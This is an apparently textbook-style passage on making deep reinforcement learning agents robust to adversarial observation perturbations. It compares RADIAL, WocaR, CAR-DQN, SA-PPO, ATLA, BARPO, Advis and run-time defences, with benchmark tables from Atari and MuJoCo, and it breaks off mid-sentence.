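Oikarinen and colleagues introduced RADIAL in 2021. Like the convex version of SA-DQN, it uses network bounds during training, but it builds its loss directly from them. For each action, the bounds give the lowest and highest Q-value that any observation in B(s) could produce. Suppose the best action's range is 4.0 to 5.0 and another action's range is 3.0 to 4.4. The ranges overlap by 0.4, so a false observation might make the agent switch actions. RADIAL's loss penalises such overlaps, especially when the other action has a much lower Q-value in the true state. Confusing two equally good actions therefore adds little to the loss.

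In *Efficient Adversarial Training without Attacking*, Liang, Sun and colleagues (2022) compared RADIAL with SA-DQN and their own method, WocaR. The table gives average returns over 50 episodes at ε = 3/255, three times the budget in the 2020 tests.

| Agent | Pong, clean | Pong, PGD | Pong, PA-AD | BankHeist, clean | BankHeist, PGD | BankHeist, PA-AD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | 21.0 | −21.0 | −19.0 | 1308 | 0 | 102 |
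| SA-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 18.7 | 1245 | 1176 | 489 |
| RADIAL-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 13.2 | 1178 | 1176 | 508 |
| WocaR-DQN | 21.0 | 21.0 | 19.7 | 1220 | 1214 | 754 |

RADIAL took about 17 hours to train and SA-DQN about 35 on the same hardware, probably because RADIAL relies on interval bounds, which take less computation. The two performed equally well under PGD in both games. In BankHeist, PA-AD cut each agent's return by more than half, a weakness that testing with PGD alone would have missed.

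### WocaR: learning the worst-case value

Liang and colleagues illustrate this weakness with two routes home, a short one that passes close to a bomb and a long one that avoids it. Suppose the short route is worth 10, the long one 9, and stepping on the bomb −10. A smooth policy changes its action only slightly under attack, but beside the bomb a slight change is enough to make the agent step on it. A smoothness penalty depends only on how much the action changes, not on the consequences, so it gives the agent no reason to take the long route.

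WocaR, short for worst-case-aware robust reinforcement learning, adds that reason. Let A(s) be the set of actions that the policy would take on some observation in B(s). WocaR trains a second critic, W, to satisfy

W(s, a) = E[ R(s, a, s′) + γ · min over a′ in A(s′) of W(s′, a′) ]

where E is the average over possible next states. For a policy without randomness, this is the same worst case that the Bellman equation for attacking a fixed policy describes. The only difference is that the minimum runs over the actions an attacker can cause instead of the observations that cause them.

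Training then has three parts.

1. Network bounds give a set of actions that contains A(s′), and W learns from steps the agent has already recorded, taking the worst action in that set.
2. The policy learns to prefer actions with a high W as well as a high ordinary value. In the bomb example, the short route has a worst case of −10 and the long one 9. With equal weights, the averages are 0 and 9, so the agent takes the long route.
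3. A smoothness penalty like SA-PPO's applies with a larger weight in states where the best and worst actions have very different Q-values.

WocaR trains no attacker and needs no extra steps in the environment. WocaR-DQN took about 18 hours to train, only an hour more than RADIAL, even though it maintains three Q-networks. In BankHeist it kept 62% of its clean return under the PA-AD attack, while SA-DQN and RADIAL kept about 40%. In Pong, WocaR and SA-DQN differed by only one point, less than the variation between episodes.

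On robot tasks, Liang and colleagues compared WocaR mainly with agents trained against a learned attacker. On Walker2d, WocaR's agent earned a 20% higher return under the strongest attack than an agent trained against one such attacker, PA-AD, and took about half as many training steps and half the time. On Ant, it needed three quarters as many steps. The Walker2d agent trained against PA-AD hopped on one leg, which Liang and colleagues suspect was a habit fitted to that attacker, while WocaR's agent lowered its body.

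In theory W never overestimates the worst-case return, because the bounds can only add actions to A(s′), but W is a trained network and can be wrong. It is least reliable for actions that the agent has hardly ever tried in a given state, and those may be the actions that an attacker would cause. For continuous actions, the search for the worst action is also approximate. Liang and colleagues found that W rose and fell with the measured return under PA-AD during training, but on a different scale. W is therefore useful as a training signal, but a certificate needs a separate proof.

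### CAR-DQN: reducing the largest error

CAR-DQN is the training method that Li and colleagues built on the argument behind their ISA-MDP. It aims to keep the largest error small, and not only the average. A DQN learns by reducing its Bellman error, the gap between Q(s, a) and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. CAR-DQN measures this gap at the worst observation in B(s):

max over o in B(s) of | r + γ max over a′ of Q̄(s′, a′) − Q(o, a) |

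Here Q̄ is a slowly updated copy of the network, which DQN training uses to keep its targets steady. Ideally, training would reduce the largest such error over all states and actions. CAR-DQN can only sample them, so it gives the most weight to the steps with the largest errors in each batch while still learning from the others.

At a false observation, CAR-DQN requires the network to output the correct value for the true state, whereas SA-DQN requires it to keep the same top action. CAR-DQN's single loss therefore covers both accuracy and smoothness, with no separate penalty to balance against the reward. The extra computation is a search for the worst observation at every sampled step, much as in SA-DQN.

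CAR-DQN's high scores under PGD in four Atari games are weak evidence of robustness, because SA-DQN and RADIAL also looked strong under PGD in BankHeist until Liang and colleagues attacked them with PA-AD. If two states that need different actions can produce the same observation, a Q-network without memory cannot output the correct values for both, so its largest error cannot fall to zero.

### How far smoothing can go

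In 2021 Zhang and colleagues tested SA-PPO against their learned attacker and five older attacks. For each task they trained 21 agents at every value of κ, kept the value whose median agent was the most robust, and reported that agent's results.

| Task | PPO, clean | SA-PPO, clean | PPO, lowest under attack | SA-PPO, lowest under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hopper | 3167 | 3705 | 636 | 1076 |
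| Walker2d | 4472 | 4487 | 1086 | 2908 |
| HalfCheetah | 7117 | 3632 | −660 | 3028 |
| Ant | 5687 | 4292 | −872 | 2511 |

SA-PPO did better than ordinary PPO under attack on all four robots. Clean return fell by nearly half on HalfCheetah, did not fall on Walker2d, and rose on Hopper. In the 2020 tests, SA-PPO with SGLD had also raised clean return on Humanoid, from 5271 to 6624. Repeated training runs showed the same pattern.

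Hopper was the weakest result, because even the best κ left the agent with less than a third of its clean return. Zhang and colleagues therefore increased κ further. They report that no value produced an agent that matched those they trained against a learned attacker, and that clean return fell to 1436 at κ = 1, the largest value they tried. One would expect this drop, because the penalty applies to every difference in action, including those that keep a one-legged robot upright.

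The agents that did better than SA-PPO on Hopper also had a memory, which makes the comparison less clear-cut. A recurrent agent trained against the learned attacker had a lowest return of 1224, compared with 1076 for SA-PPO. A memoryless agent trained the same way, with the same kind of network as SA-PPO, had 976. The recurrent agent's lead is also uncertain. SA-PPO's returns had a standard deviation of 791 over 50 episodes, so its average could easily be off by 100 points or more. Memory alone was not enough, as a recurrent agent with ordinary training fell to 784.

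The clearest improvement came from combining the two methods. When Zhang and colleagues added a smoothness penalty to the recurrent agent trained against a learned attacker, its lowest return on Hopper rose from 1224 to 1772. This fits the distinction between a network that overreacts to small changes and a policy that depends on exact information. The gridworld has no network to smooth, and forcing the agent to act alike in neighbouring cells would only stop it from turning where it needs to.

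## Training a policy against an attacker that learns

A smoothness penalty changes how a policy responds to single observations, but the agent still trains in episodes without attacks. In adversarial training, an attacker alters what the agent observes, and the agent learns from the reward it earns under attack.

The simplest version applies a ready-made per-step attack to some or all of the training frames, and it has worked badly. A DQN trained this way on Pong still lost every point under a PGD attack. For robots, Pattanaik and colleagues trained agents against their critic attack in 2018, and Zhang and colleagues tested the method against stronger attacks in 2021. A Hopper agent trained with it scored 2755 without an attacker and 2681 under the critic attack, so the training did protect against that attack. But a learned attacker reduced the agent's score to 291, while ordinary PPO, with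 no defence, still scored 636 under a learned attacker.

### What a weak attacker can teach

An agent learns to avoid a mistake only if the mistake happens during training and lowers its reward. The critic attack causes few such mistakes. It lowered the return of an ordinary Walker2d agent from 4472 to 3424, while a learned attacker lowered it to 1086. An agent that trains against the critic attack therefore still collects most of its usual reward, so training does little to change how it walks. It becomes used to the observations this attack produces, which are a tiny part of B(s).

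The critic attack also relies on the agent's own value network, which changes during training. If the network's gradients become misleading, the attack gets weaker and the agent's return under attack rises, even though the policy is no more robust. The training curve looks the same as it would if the policy had become more robust.

### ATLA: two learners taking turns

Zhang and colleagues replaced the ready-made attack with SA-RL, their learned attacker, and trained it alongside the agent. Their method, alternating training with learned adversaries (ATLA), repeats two steps.

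1. The attacker stays fixed while the agent plays a batch of steps. At each step the agent receives an altered observation o, takes an action a and earns a reward r. PPO then updates the agent from the records of o, a, r and the next altered observation.
2. The agent stays fixed while the attacker plays a batch of steps and learns from the true states and negated rewards, as in SA-RL.

Zhang and colleagues gave each side one update per round and did not tune this ratio.

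Zhang and colleagues found that training the agent on the true state s instead of the observation o gave worse agents, even though s is available to the program throughout. The agent chose its action after receiving o, so the reward is evidence about how to act on o. Updating the policy at s would attribute the reward to an input that the policy never received. Training on s would also estimate values as if the agent could observe the true state.

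Learning under attack is harder than ordinary learning, so Zhang and colleagues trained ATLA agents for 5 million steps on Hopper, Walker2d and HalfCheetah, compared with 2 million for ordinary agents. On Ant, they trained both for 10 million. They also sometimes had to raise the entropy bonus, a reward for varied actions, because otherwise the agent explored too little to learn to cope with the attacker.

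Memory can help the agent when the attacker is fixed, so Zhang and colleagues trained both a memoryless and a recurrent version of each agent. The recurrent versions used a long short-term memory network (LSTM), which carries a summary of past observations from step to step.

Results vary a lot between training runs. For each method and robot, Zhang and colleagues trained 21 agents with the same settings, attacked all of them with random noise, the critic attack, MAD and RS, and ranked them by their lowest return. They ran the learned attack only on the median agent and reported that agent's results. This avoids reporting a lucky run, but the median agent under the four quicker attacks may not be the median under the learned one.

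Each cell of the table gives the clean return first and then the lowest return under any of the six attacks.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3167 / 636 | 4472 / 1086 | 7117 / −660 | 5687 / −872 |
| Against the critic attack | 2755 / 291 | 4058 / 733 | 5241 / 447 | 3469 / −672 |
| ATLA, memoryless | 2559 / 976 | 3138 / 2213 | 5417 / 2170 | 4894 / 33 |
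| Ordinary PPO, recurrent | 3060 / 784 | 2785 / 1259 | 5609 / −886 | 5696 / −513 |
| ATLA, recurrent | 3487 / 1224 | 3920 / 3219 | 5766 / 2485 | 5612 / 716 |
| ATLA, recurrent, with smoothness penalty | 3291 / 1772 | 3842 / 3239 | 6157 / 4806 | 5359 / 3765 |

Memoryless ATLA did better under attack than ordinary PPO on every robot, and much better than training against the critic attack. But it did worse than SA-PPO, which uses a smoothness penalty, on all four robots. On Walker2d, for example, it scored 2213 and SA-PPO scored 2908. Zhang and colleagues' own results therefore contradict their statement that it outperforms SA-PPO on Hopper and Walker2d.

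Ant was the worst case, with a return of 33. One likely reason is that the attacker has to learn to choose 111 numbers per step, and if it learns slowly, the agent trains against something close to noise. Another is that ATLA does not directly stop the network from overreacting to small changes. Under MAD, the memoryless ATLA agent scored 1891 on Ant, hardly more than the undefended agent's 1759, so its actions were still easy to disturb.

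Memory raised the agent's lowest return on all four robots under ATLA. It made less difference with ordinary training. There, the recurrent agent's lowest return was still negative on HalfCheetah and Ant, and on HalfCheetah it was worse than that of the agent without memory.

Adding the smoothness penalty to recurrent ATLA brought the largest gain. The lowest return rose from 716 to 3765 on Ant and from 2485 to 4806 on HalfCheetah, but the penalty made no difference on Walker2d. The combination did better than SA-PPO on all four robots, which supports the view that ATLA and the penalty fix different weaknesses.

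### Better attackers and a longer memory of old ones

PA-ATLA keeps the alternating loop but uses PA-AD as the attacker. On Ant, this attacker learns to choose eight numbers at each step instead of 111, so it should learn strong attacks much sooner. It does need the policy's gradients, but a designer always has them.

Training against a stronger attacker does not guarantee general robustness, since the agent can specialise in resisting that attacker. The Walker2d agent that hopped on one leg after PA-ATLA training may be an example.

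Alternation can also cycle. In the two-state task, suppose the attacker starts by always swapping the two observations. The agent learns to do the opposite of what it observes. The attacker's best reply is to stop swapping, so the agent learns to follow its observations again, and the attacker resumes swapping. Each side beats its latest opponent, but the agent never settles on the coin toss, which does equally well against both attackers.

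GRAD, the training method from the 2023 paper on temporally coupled perturbations, addresses this problem. It treats training as a zero-sum game between the agent and the attacker and looks for an approximate equilibrium. Each side keeps the policies it has learned, and each new policy trains against a mixture of the other side's policies. In the two-state task, an equal mixture of "always swap" and "never swap" makes the observation uninformative, so the agent can't earn more than 5 on average if both starting states are equally likely.

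GRAD limits how fast the attacker can change its perturbation, which makes memory more useful to the agent. If the limit is 0.03 per step, an agent that has worked out the current error in a sensor can predict the next error to within 0.03, but an agent without memory can't use this. The game-theoretic method requires training a series of agents and attackers, while ATLA trains one of each.

### How the strongest attacker can spoil learning

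Li, Lv and colleagues argue that training against the strongest available attacker can trap the agent in a poor policy. They compared ordinary PPO with adversarially robust policy optimisation (ARPO), which maximises only the return under the worst attack. Without an attack, ARPO's return was lower than PPO's by 32% on Hopper, just over half on Walker2d, 68% on Ant and 72% on HalfCheetah. On Humanoid, it was almost 90% lower, at 551 compared with 5227.

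The agents became hard to attack, but the Ant agent's return without an attack was 1709, not far above what the robot earns by standing still, so it had learned to do little that an attacker could disrupt.

Li, Lv and colleagues do not think the task forces this choice. They start from the ISA-MDP, in which the best policy without an attacker is also the best under attack. Ordinary training and ARPO therefore have the same ideal solution there, but differ in which policies gradient training finds on the way to it.

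Gradient methods stop at what Li, Lv and colleagues call a first-order stationary policy, where the gradient is zero and training has no direction in which to improve, even if a far better policy exists elsewhere. They prove that ARPO approaches such a policy, under conditions that they acknowledge deep networks may not meet, and note that ordinary training does so at the same rate. ARPO's objective and the ordinary one differ in how many bad stationary policies they have.

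They built a small task to show how a trap arises, with two states, two actions (here called A and B) and a discount factor of 0.9. The attacker can show the policy either state in place of the other. The table lists the value of each deterministic policy when there is no attack.

| Action in state 1 | Action in state 2 | Value from state 1 | Value from state 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | A | 0.16 | 1.89 |
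| B | A | −0.81 | 1.26 |
| B | B | −0.95 | −0.35 |
| A | B | −2.47 | −1.71 |

"Always A" is best in both states. It is also immune to attack, because it ignores the observation.

Suppose training starts at "always B". Without an attacker, the agent can easily improve in two steps. It first learns to take A in state 2, which raises both values, and then to take A in state 1, which raises them again.

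An attacker blocks this route. As soon as the agent becomes more likely to take A when it observes state 2, the attacker swaps the two observations. The agent then takes A in state 1 and B in state 2, which is the worst policy in the table. Making A more likely when the agent observes state 1 also lowers the return, because A in state 1 raises the return only once the agent takes A in state 2 often enough. Making A more likely in both states together would make the swap harmless, but the return falls before it rises. An agent that chooses A or B with equal probability in both states has an average value of about −0.86, compared with −0.65 for "always B".

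Every small step away from "always B" therefore reduces the return under the strongest attacker, although "always A" would be far better. When Li, Lv and colleagues ran experiments on a simple task of this kind, about a third of the starting policies ended in such a trap. They call these policies "sticky".

The example proves that worst-case training can get stuck where ordinary training does not. It is less certain that this explains the losses on robots, because the version of ARPO they ran differs from the version they analysed. Their program collects episodes with no attacker present. For each recorded step, it then uses PGD to look for the observation that most worsens PPO's own training objective, and updates the policy on that observation. The program trains no attacker, and its search treats each step separately, without accounting for where a false observation would have led.

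ATLA's results also suggest that training against a learned attacker need not reduce clean return so much. Memoryless ATLA lost between 14% and 30% of the clean return of ordinary PPO, and recurrent ATLA lost almost nothing compared with a recurrent PPO agent. ATLA's attacker gets only one update per round and is surely far from the strongest possible. This may partly explain why it harms learning less, which would fit Li, Lv and colleagues' explanation. But ATLA also trained for longer and used different settings, so the comparison is only suggestive.

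### BARPO: an attacker that ignores the reward

Li, Lv and colleagues' remedy is to change the attacker's objective. In BARPO, short for bilevel ARPO, the attacker looks for the observation that changes the policy's action distribution the most, regardless of the effect on the return, as in the MAD attack. One round of BAR-PPO, the version built on PPO, works as follows.

1. The agent plays a batch of ordinary episodes without an attacker.
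2. PPO estimates each action's advantage, which is how much better the action turned out than the agent expected.
3. For every visited state s, ten noisy gradient steps look for the observation o in B(s) that maximises the KL divergence between π(·|s) and π(·|o).
4. PPO updates the policy so that it takes good actions on o, using the advantages from step 2. It adds the ordinary loss on the true observations, and a number κ sets the weight of the attacked part.

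SA-PPO uses the same search, but it trains the policy to respond to o as it would to s, whether that action is good or bad. BARPO instead favors actions on o that have worked well in s.

An attacker that ignores the reward sometimes helps the agent, and in the two-state trap this help lets the agent escape. Suppose the agent at "always B" becomes slightly more likely to take A when it observes state 1. A reward-minimising attacker would report the states truthfully, because A is harmful in state 1. BARPO's attacker swaps the two states in its reports, because the swap changes the agent's behaviour. The agent therefore takes A more often in state 2, where A is useful, and its return rises. Once it reliably takes A on observing state 1, it gains by also taking A on observing state 2, and so reaches "always A".

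The table again gives the clean return and then the lowest return under six attacks, which here include both SA-RL and PA-AD. Each result is from the median agent of 17. "Clean loss" means the ordinary PPO loss on true observations, which Li, Lv and colleagues call guidance.

| Training | Hopper | Walker2d | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary PPO | 3081 / 79 | 4662 / 336 | 5048 / −213 | 5381 / −3107 |
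| SA-PPO | 3518 / 1286 | 4875 / 997 | 4780 / 1443 | 5367 / 2355 |
| ARPO | 2101 / 1001 | 2095 / 1270 | 1412 / 1079 | 1709 / 1648 |
| ARPO with clean loss | 3699 / 1130 | 4206 / 2496 | 4997 / 1086 | 5390 / 1185 |
| BARPO without clean loss | 3675 / 1037 | 4287 / 3473 | 3619 / 3337 | 3647 / 2659 |
| BARPO | 3684 / 1340 | 4732 / 2699 | 4837 / 3181 | 5024 / 2825 |

Changing only the attacker's goal raised the clean return on every robot by between 75% and 156%. It also roughly tripled the lowest return on Walker2d and HalfCheetah, but hardly changed it on Hopper.

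Adding the clean loss to ARPO restored the clean return as well as BARPO did, and on Ant even better, so fixing low clean returns does not by itself require a new attacker. But under attack, ARPO with the clean loss fell to 1086 on HalfCheetah and 1185 on Ant, while BARPO kept 3181 and 2825. On Walker2d the two were about 200 points apart, well within the variation between episodes.

BARPO and SA-PPO search for the same observation, so comparing them isolates the other half of the design. BARPO's lowest return was higher than SA-PPO's on all four robots, by a wide margin on Walker2d and HalfCheetah but by only 54 points on Hopper. SA-PPO had the higher clean return on Walker2d and Ant.

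Li, Lv and colleagues attribute BARPO's better agents to a smoother path to good policies. Their ablation does not rule out a simpler explanation. ARPO's search depends on the estimated advantage of a single sampled action. This estimate is noisy, and when its sign is wrong, the attacker helps the agent. BARPO's search needs only the policy network, so BARPO may produce better agents partly because its attack is more reliable.

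Clean and worst-case return also still conflict, and κ controls the balance between them. On Ant, raising κ from 0.1 to 1 lowered the clean return from 5596 to 5024 and raised the lowest return under attack from 439 to 2825. HalfCheetah shows the same pattern, but on Hopper the smallest κ gave the lowest return both with and without an attack, and the middle value, 0.3, gave the highest. On Walker2d, removing the clean loss from BARPO raised its return under attack by 774, to 3473, but lowered its clean return by 445.

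Results were less sensitive to the number of search steps. With 10, 15 or 20 steps, the Ant agent's lowest return stayed between 4171 and 4333. These figures seem to leave out the learned attacks, since 4171 is the agent's return under RS and its return under PA-AD was 2825.

Unlike ATLA, BARPO and smoothness penalties never run the agent through attacked episodes during training, so it gets no practice in the states an attack would lead it to.

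### Setting the strength of the attack

An attacker's strength can also vary during training, most commonly through a schedule that raises the budget ε from zero. BARPO, like SA-PPO, raises ε over the first three quarters of training and keeps it at its maximum for the rest. The agent first learns to walk, then to walk under growing disturbance.

A fixed schedule doesn't adjust to the agent's performance. A2P-SAC, which Liu, Kuang and Wang proposed in 2024 for attacks on actions, makes the attacker stronger while the agent performs well and weaker when training becomes unstable. An older method by Ma, Driggs-Campbell and Kochenderfer includes a penalty for large perturbations in the attacker's objective. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues object that such controls apply the same strength everywhere. For example, if a strong attack always stops the agent from crossing the narrow bridge, the agent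 never learns what lies beyond it.

Their alternative, published in January 2026, adjusts the attack to the situation. A "reward-preserving" attack must leave a share α of what is at stake within reach:

Q under this attack ≥ Q under the worst attack + α · (Q without an attack − Q under the worst attack)

Each Q here is the value for an agent that has adapted as well as possible to the attack. If an action is worth 10 without an attack and 2 under the worst one, then with α = 0.6 the attack must leave the agent able to achieve at least 6.8. A strong perturbation satisfies this in open country, but only a faint one does on the bridge.

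How cautious the agent becomes also depends on α. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues show that, roughly, the agent switches to a safer option when the reward it gains in the worst case exceeds α/(1 − α) times the reward it gives up without an attacker. For α = 0.6 the factor is 1.5. In the example of the two routes home, the long route earns 1 point less without an attacker but 19 points more under attack, so the agent still takes it. But if the attacker's budget is so large that the worst attack removes all reward everywhere, safe and risky options become equally bad under attack, and the agent goes back to preferring whatever is best without an attacker.

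Nobody can compute these values for a neural-network agent, so the practical method approximates them. It keeps a slowly updated copy of the agent and trains a critic to predict that copy's return for any attack strength. At each step it tries 40 strengths and finds the largest whose predicted return stays above the threshold. It then draws the attack strength at random from a distribution set so that only 1% of draws exceed this limit. With the chosen exponential distribution, the average strength is only about a fifth of the limit, so the agent trains mostly against weak attacks.

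They tested the method on HalfCheetah by taking an agent trained for 20 million steps and fine-tuning it for another 30 million. Values of α between 0.3 and 0.7 worked well, and 0.6 worked best. The agent trained with α = 0.6 held up over a wider range of attack strengths than agents trained at one strength or at uniformly random strengths, and it kept more of its clean return. At some strengths, an agent trained for exactly that strength did slightly better.

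This evidence is encouraging but limited, because it comes from one robot, three training runs per setting and only per-step attacks. An attacker that plans ahead could save its perturbations for moments when the critic's value estimates are wrong.

Designers may also want robustness to attacks on observations and actions together. ATLA's loop would allow this, because the best attack on a fixed agent is still the solution of an ordinary MDP when the attacker can alter both. The attacker for Ant would output 119 numbers instead of 111. But the agent needs different skills to handle each kind of attack. After an altered action, it still sees correctly where it ended up and can correct the mistake, whereas a false observation may also hide the mistake it causes. It seems sensible to train and test against each attack separately before combining them, because a drop in return under the combined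 attack does not show which one the agent fails to handle.

### Estimating the damage from clean episodes

ATLA needs extra episodes to train its attacker. Andam and colleagues try to avoid these with adversarial importance sampling (Advis, September 2026), which estimates the return under attack from the ordinary episodes that PPO has already collected.

Importance sampling is a standard way to judge one policy from another policy's records. If the second policy would have taken a recorded sequence of actions twice as often as the first, each such episode counts double. In Advis the second policy is a pessimistic version of the agent. Network bounds give the range of probabilities that each recorded action could have under any observation in B(s). The pessimistic version takes the lowest probability if the action turned out better than expected and the highest if it turned out worse. The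 weight of an episode up to step t is then

ρₜ = π′(a₀|s₀)/π(a₀|s₀) × π′(a₁|s₁)/π(a₁|s₁) × … × π′(aₜ|sₜ)/π(aₜ|sₜ)

where π′ is the pessimistic version and π is the policy that played the episode. Multiplying the ratios is what lets the estimate reflect an attack that continues over many steps. A smoothness penalty treats each step alone.

The same multiplication makes the estimate unstable. If every ratio is 0.95, the weight after 100 steps is about 0.006, and if every ratio is 1.05, it is about 131. A few episodes can then determine the whole result. Andam and colleagues therefore cut episodes into shorter windows, cap or rescale the weights, and raise ε gradually so that π′ stays close to π early in training. However, with shorter windows the estimate accounts for fewer future steps, which reduces the method's main advantage.

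They propose three ways to use the estimate: maximise it, minimise its squared distance from the clean return, or penalise only the amount by which it falls short of the clean return. The last two have the same weakness as relative loss, because a policy that earns nothing with or without an attacker satisfies them perfectly. The ordinary PPO loss has to keep training from producing such a policy.

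The pessimistic policy may not match any real attack, because it takes the worst probability for each action separately, and a single false observation may not be able to produce them all. Loose network bounds exaggerate the damage further. The estimate therefore serves as a training signal, but a low value does not prove that an attacker could do that much harm. Andam and colleagues report better worst-case returns than existing methods on MuJoCo robots, in tests against a much larger set of learned attackers than usual.

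### Choosing a method and watching it train

The methods differ in what they add to ordinary PPO.

| Method | Extra steps in the environment | Extra networks | Considers attacks over many steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| SA-PPO | None | None | No |
| BARPO | None | None | No |
| Advis | None | None | Yes, within a window |
| WocaR | None | A worst-case critic | Yes |
| Reward-preserving attacks | None for a separate attacker | A reference policy and two critics | In the choice of strength only |
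| ATLA and PA-ATLA | Yes, to train the attacker | An attacker | Yes |

A reasonable order of work on a robot task would be:

1. Train several ordinary agents, to learn what clean return is possible and how much it varies between runs.
2. Add a smoothness penalty or BARPO with a gradual increase in ε, and try κ at 0.1, 0.3 and 1.
3. If learned attacks still do too much damage, train a recurrent agent with ATLA and keep the smoothness penalty. For long observations, use PA-ATLA's attacker.
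4. If the agent stops learning under attack, weaken the attack before changing anything else, first with a slower schedule and then with a limit that depends on the state.

Three curves are worth recording: the clean return, the return against the training attacker, and the return under an attack not used in training. The third matters most, because the second can rise just because the attacker has stopped learning. Zhang and colleagues ran the RS attack on saved copies of their recurrent ATLA agents trained with the smoothness penalty, and found the following on Hopper.

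| Share of training completed | Clean return | Return under RS |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 3440 | 716 |
| 40% | 1161 | 631 |
| 60% | 3013 | 1089 |
| 80% | 3569 | 3181 |
| 100% | 3291 | 2244 |

The agent recovered from the drop at 40% of training, though anyone who stopped there would have seen a failure. The copy saved at 80% also did better on both measures than the final one. It is therefore worth saving copies regularly and choosing among them afterwards, as long as the final test uses fresh attacks.

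Real collapse takes several forms. Li, Lv and colleagues describe one in which the clean return falls and stays low, with the return under attack just below it. The small gap looks like robustness, so the clean return has to be compared with that of a policy that does nothing. If the return against the training attacker is no lower than under random noise, the attacker has learned nothing and training against it is wasted. If returns keep rising and falling as the agent and attacker take turns training, this suggests that the two are cycling through the same strategies, and mixing in older attackers may help. With reward-preserving attacks, the warning sign is an attack strength stuck at zero or at the maximum. Schott, Gherbi and colleagues say this happens when the critic falls behind the changing agent, and that the agent may then forget how to cope with attacks or even how to do the task.

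A single BARPO run took about 2 hours on each of the three smaller robots and 9 hours on Ant, using one machine without a graphics card. This is roughly twice as long as ordinary PPO. Training a second agent as the attacker also about doubles the computation, according to Andam and colleagues, and ATLA needs still more on the smaller robots because it trains for longer there. Most of the time goes to repeated runs. Seventeen BARPO runs on Ant take 153 hours one after another, and trying three values of κ brings the total to 19 days, not including the time to train attackers for testing.

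## Correcting observations while the agent runs

All the training methods above produce a policy that acts on whatever observation it receives. A designer can also add a step at run time, such as a program that repairs the observation, a record of which true states are still possible, or a rule for switching between policies. Some of these steps can protect a policy that somebody else trained. But they take time at every decision, and their mistakes can lower the agent's performance even when nobody is attacking it.

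### Detecting and repairing a suspicious observation

In *Defending Observation Attacks in Deep Reinforcement Learning via Detection and Denoising*, Xiong, Eappen and colleagues (2022) kept a trained robot policy unchanged and placed two autoencoders in front of it. An autoencoder is a network that compresses its input into a short code and rebuilds the input from that code. Both autoencoders also have a memory, so their output depends on earlier observations as well as the current one.

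1. The policy runs without an attacker, and the program records its observations.
2. The detector learns to rebuild these normal observations.
3. The program runs per-step attacks such as MAD on the recorded observations, and the denoiser learns to turn the results back into the originals.
4. At run time, the detector rebuilds each new observation. If any number differs from its rebuilt value by more than a threshold, the policy receives the denoiser's output. Otherwise it receives the observation as it came.

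While the defence is being trained, the robot never has to move under attack, so it does not fall over. Xiong and colleagues tested the defence on MuJoCo robots against four kinds of attack. They report that it preserved clean return and did about as well under attack as adversarial training.

The threshold limits what the detector can catch. Suppose the detector rebuilds every true value to within 0.05 and the threshold is 0.10. An attack that changes each value by at most 0.05, the usual budget for Walker2d, then never raises an alarm. A lower threshold would catch more attacks but also raise more false alarms, which do little harm if the denoiser returns normal observations almost unchanged.

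The denoiser also learns only from states that the unattacked policy visits. If an attack makes the robot stumble, the next observations may be unlike anything in the recordings. An attacker who knows the defence can also attack the denoiser and the policy as one network.

### Keeping track of what could be true

An agent that does not know the true state can also choose an action that is acceptable in every state it might be in. Suppose a delivery robot observes a clear floor, but the attacker's budget is large enough to make a hole look like clear floor. The table gives invented Q-values.

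| Action | Floor is clear | Hole ahead | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drive on | 10 | −20 | −20 |
| Go round | 6 | 5 | 5 |
| Stop | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A robot that trusts its observation drives on. A cautious robot chooses the action

argmax over a of min over s in M of Q(s, a)

where M is the set of states that could be true, so it goes round. If the floor is in fact clear, this caution costs it 4 points.

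Memory can avoid that cost. Suppose the robot knows that one step ago it was in a corridor from which no single move leads to a hole. It can then remove the hole from M and drive on. Sun and Zheng (2024), in *Belief-Enriched Pessimistic Q-Learning against Adversarial State Perturbations*, update the set at every step:

Mₜ₊₁ = {states reachable from some s in Mₜ by action aₜ} ∩ B(oₜ₊₁)

Here B(o) contains every state within ε of the observation. The true state always remains in M if the attacker keeps to its budget and the agent knows which moves are possible. An empty M is therefore a useful warning that one of these assumptions is false.

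The rule ignores how likely each state is. If the probability of a hole is p, driving on is worth 10 − 30p and going round is worth 6 − p, so driving on is better whenever p is below about 0.14. But p depends on how often the attacker disguises holes, and the robot does not have that information. An attacker can also exploit the rule's caution by choosing observations that always leave a hole possible, so that the robot keeps making detours. Sun and Zheng leave open how to build a strong attacker that manipulates the agent's belief.

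They trained Q with the same cautious rule and a simulated attacker, so the agent learns to act as it will at run time. They also bounded the loss relative to the best policy without an attacker, but the bound is too loose to be useful for long tasks. With γ = 0.99, ε = 0.01 and rewards between 0 and 1 that change by at most 1 per unit of distance, the bound is at least 394, although no policy in such a task can lose more than 100.

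Listing every possible state is practical only in small tasks. For larger ones, Sun and Zheng's BP-DQN uses a recurrent network that turns the history of observations and actions into several guesses at the true state. A recurrent policy trained with ATLA may learn to make similar inferences, but it has no explicit set of possible states to use in choosing cautious actions.

BP-DQN was tested over ten episodes per setting in a continuous gridworld, where the agent looks for gold and avoids a bomb. Under PA-AD with ε = 0.5, it earned an average reward of 177, compared with −36 for an ordinary DQN and −68 for SA-DQN. Under an attack that makes the best action less likely, BP-DQN earned 114 and the ordinary DQN 98. Both of these results had standard deviations above 100, so the second test shows no clear benefit.

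Both parts of the method mattered under a PGD attack of the same size. The cautious rule alone scored −71, belief alone scored 46, and the two together scored 176. The −71 may understate the cautious rule's performance, because that agent had trained with beliefs and then had to use random nearby states instead.

### Giving the possibilities different weights

*On Minimizing Adversarial Counterfactual Error in Adversarial RL* (Belaire, Sinha and Varakantham, 2024) weights the possible states instead of treating them alike. The method uses these weights, which represent the agent's belief about the true state, only during training, so the policy needs no extra computation at run time. Training minimizes the adversarial counterfactual error, which is the difference between the policy's value without an attacker and its value under attack, given this belief.

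Computing that difference exactly would require a model of the task. They therefore train a network to estimate a simpler quantity:

δ(o) = R(o, a) − Σₛ b(s) R(s, a) + γ E[δ(o′)]

Here a is the policy's action on observing o, and b(s) is the weight on true state s. The first two terms compare the action's reward if the observation were true with its average reward over the states that might be true. PPO then subtracts λδ from each action's estimated advantage. If the first two columns of the robot's table were immediate rewards, the gap would be 30p for driving on and p for going round, so training would discourage driving on far more.

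The weights come from a guess about what an attacker would do. In the stronger of their two versions, A3B, each candidate state s gets a score

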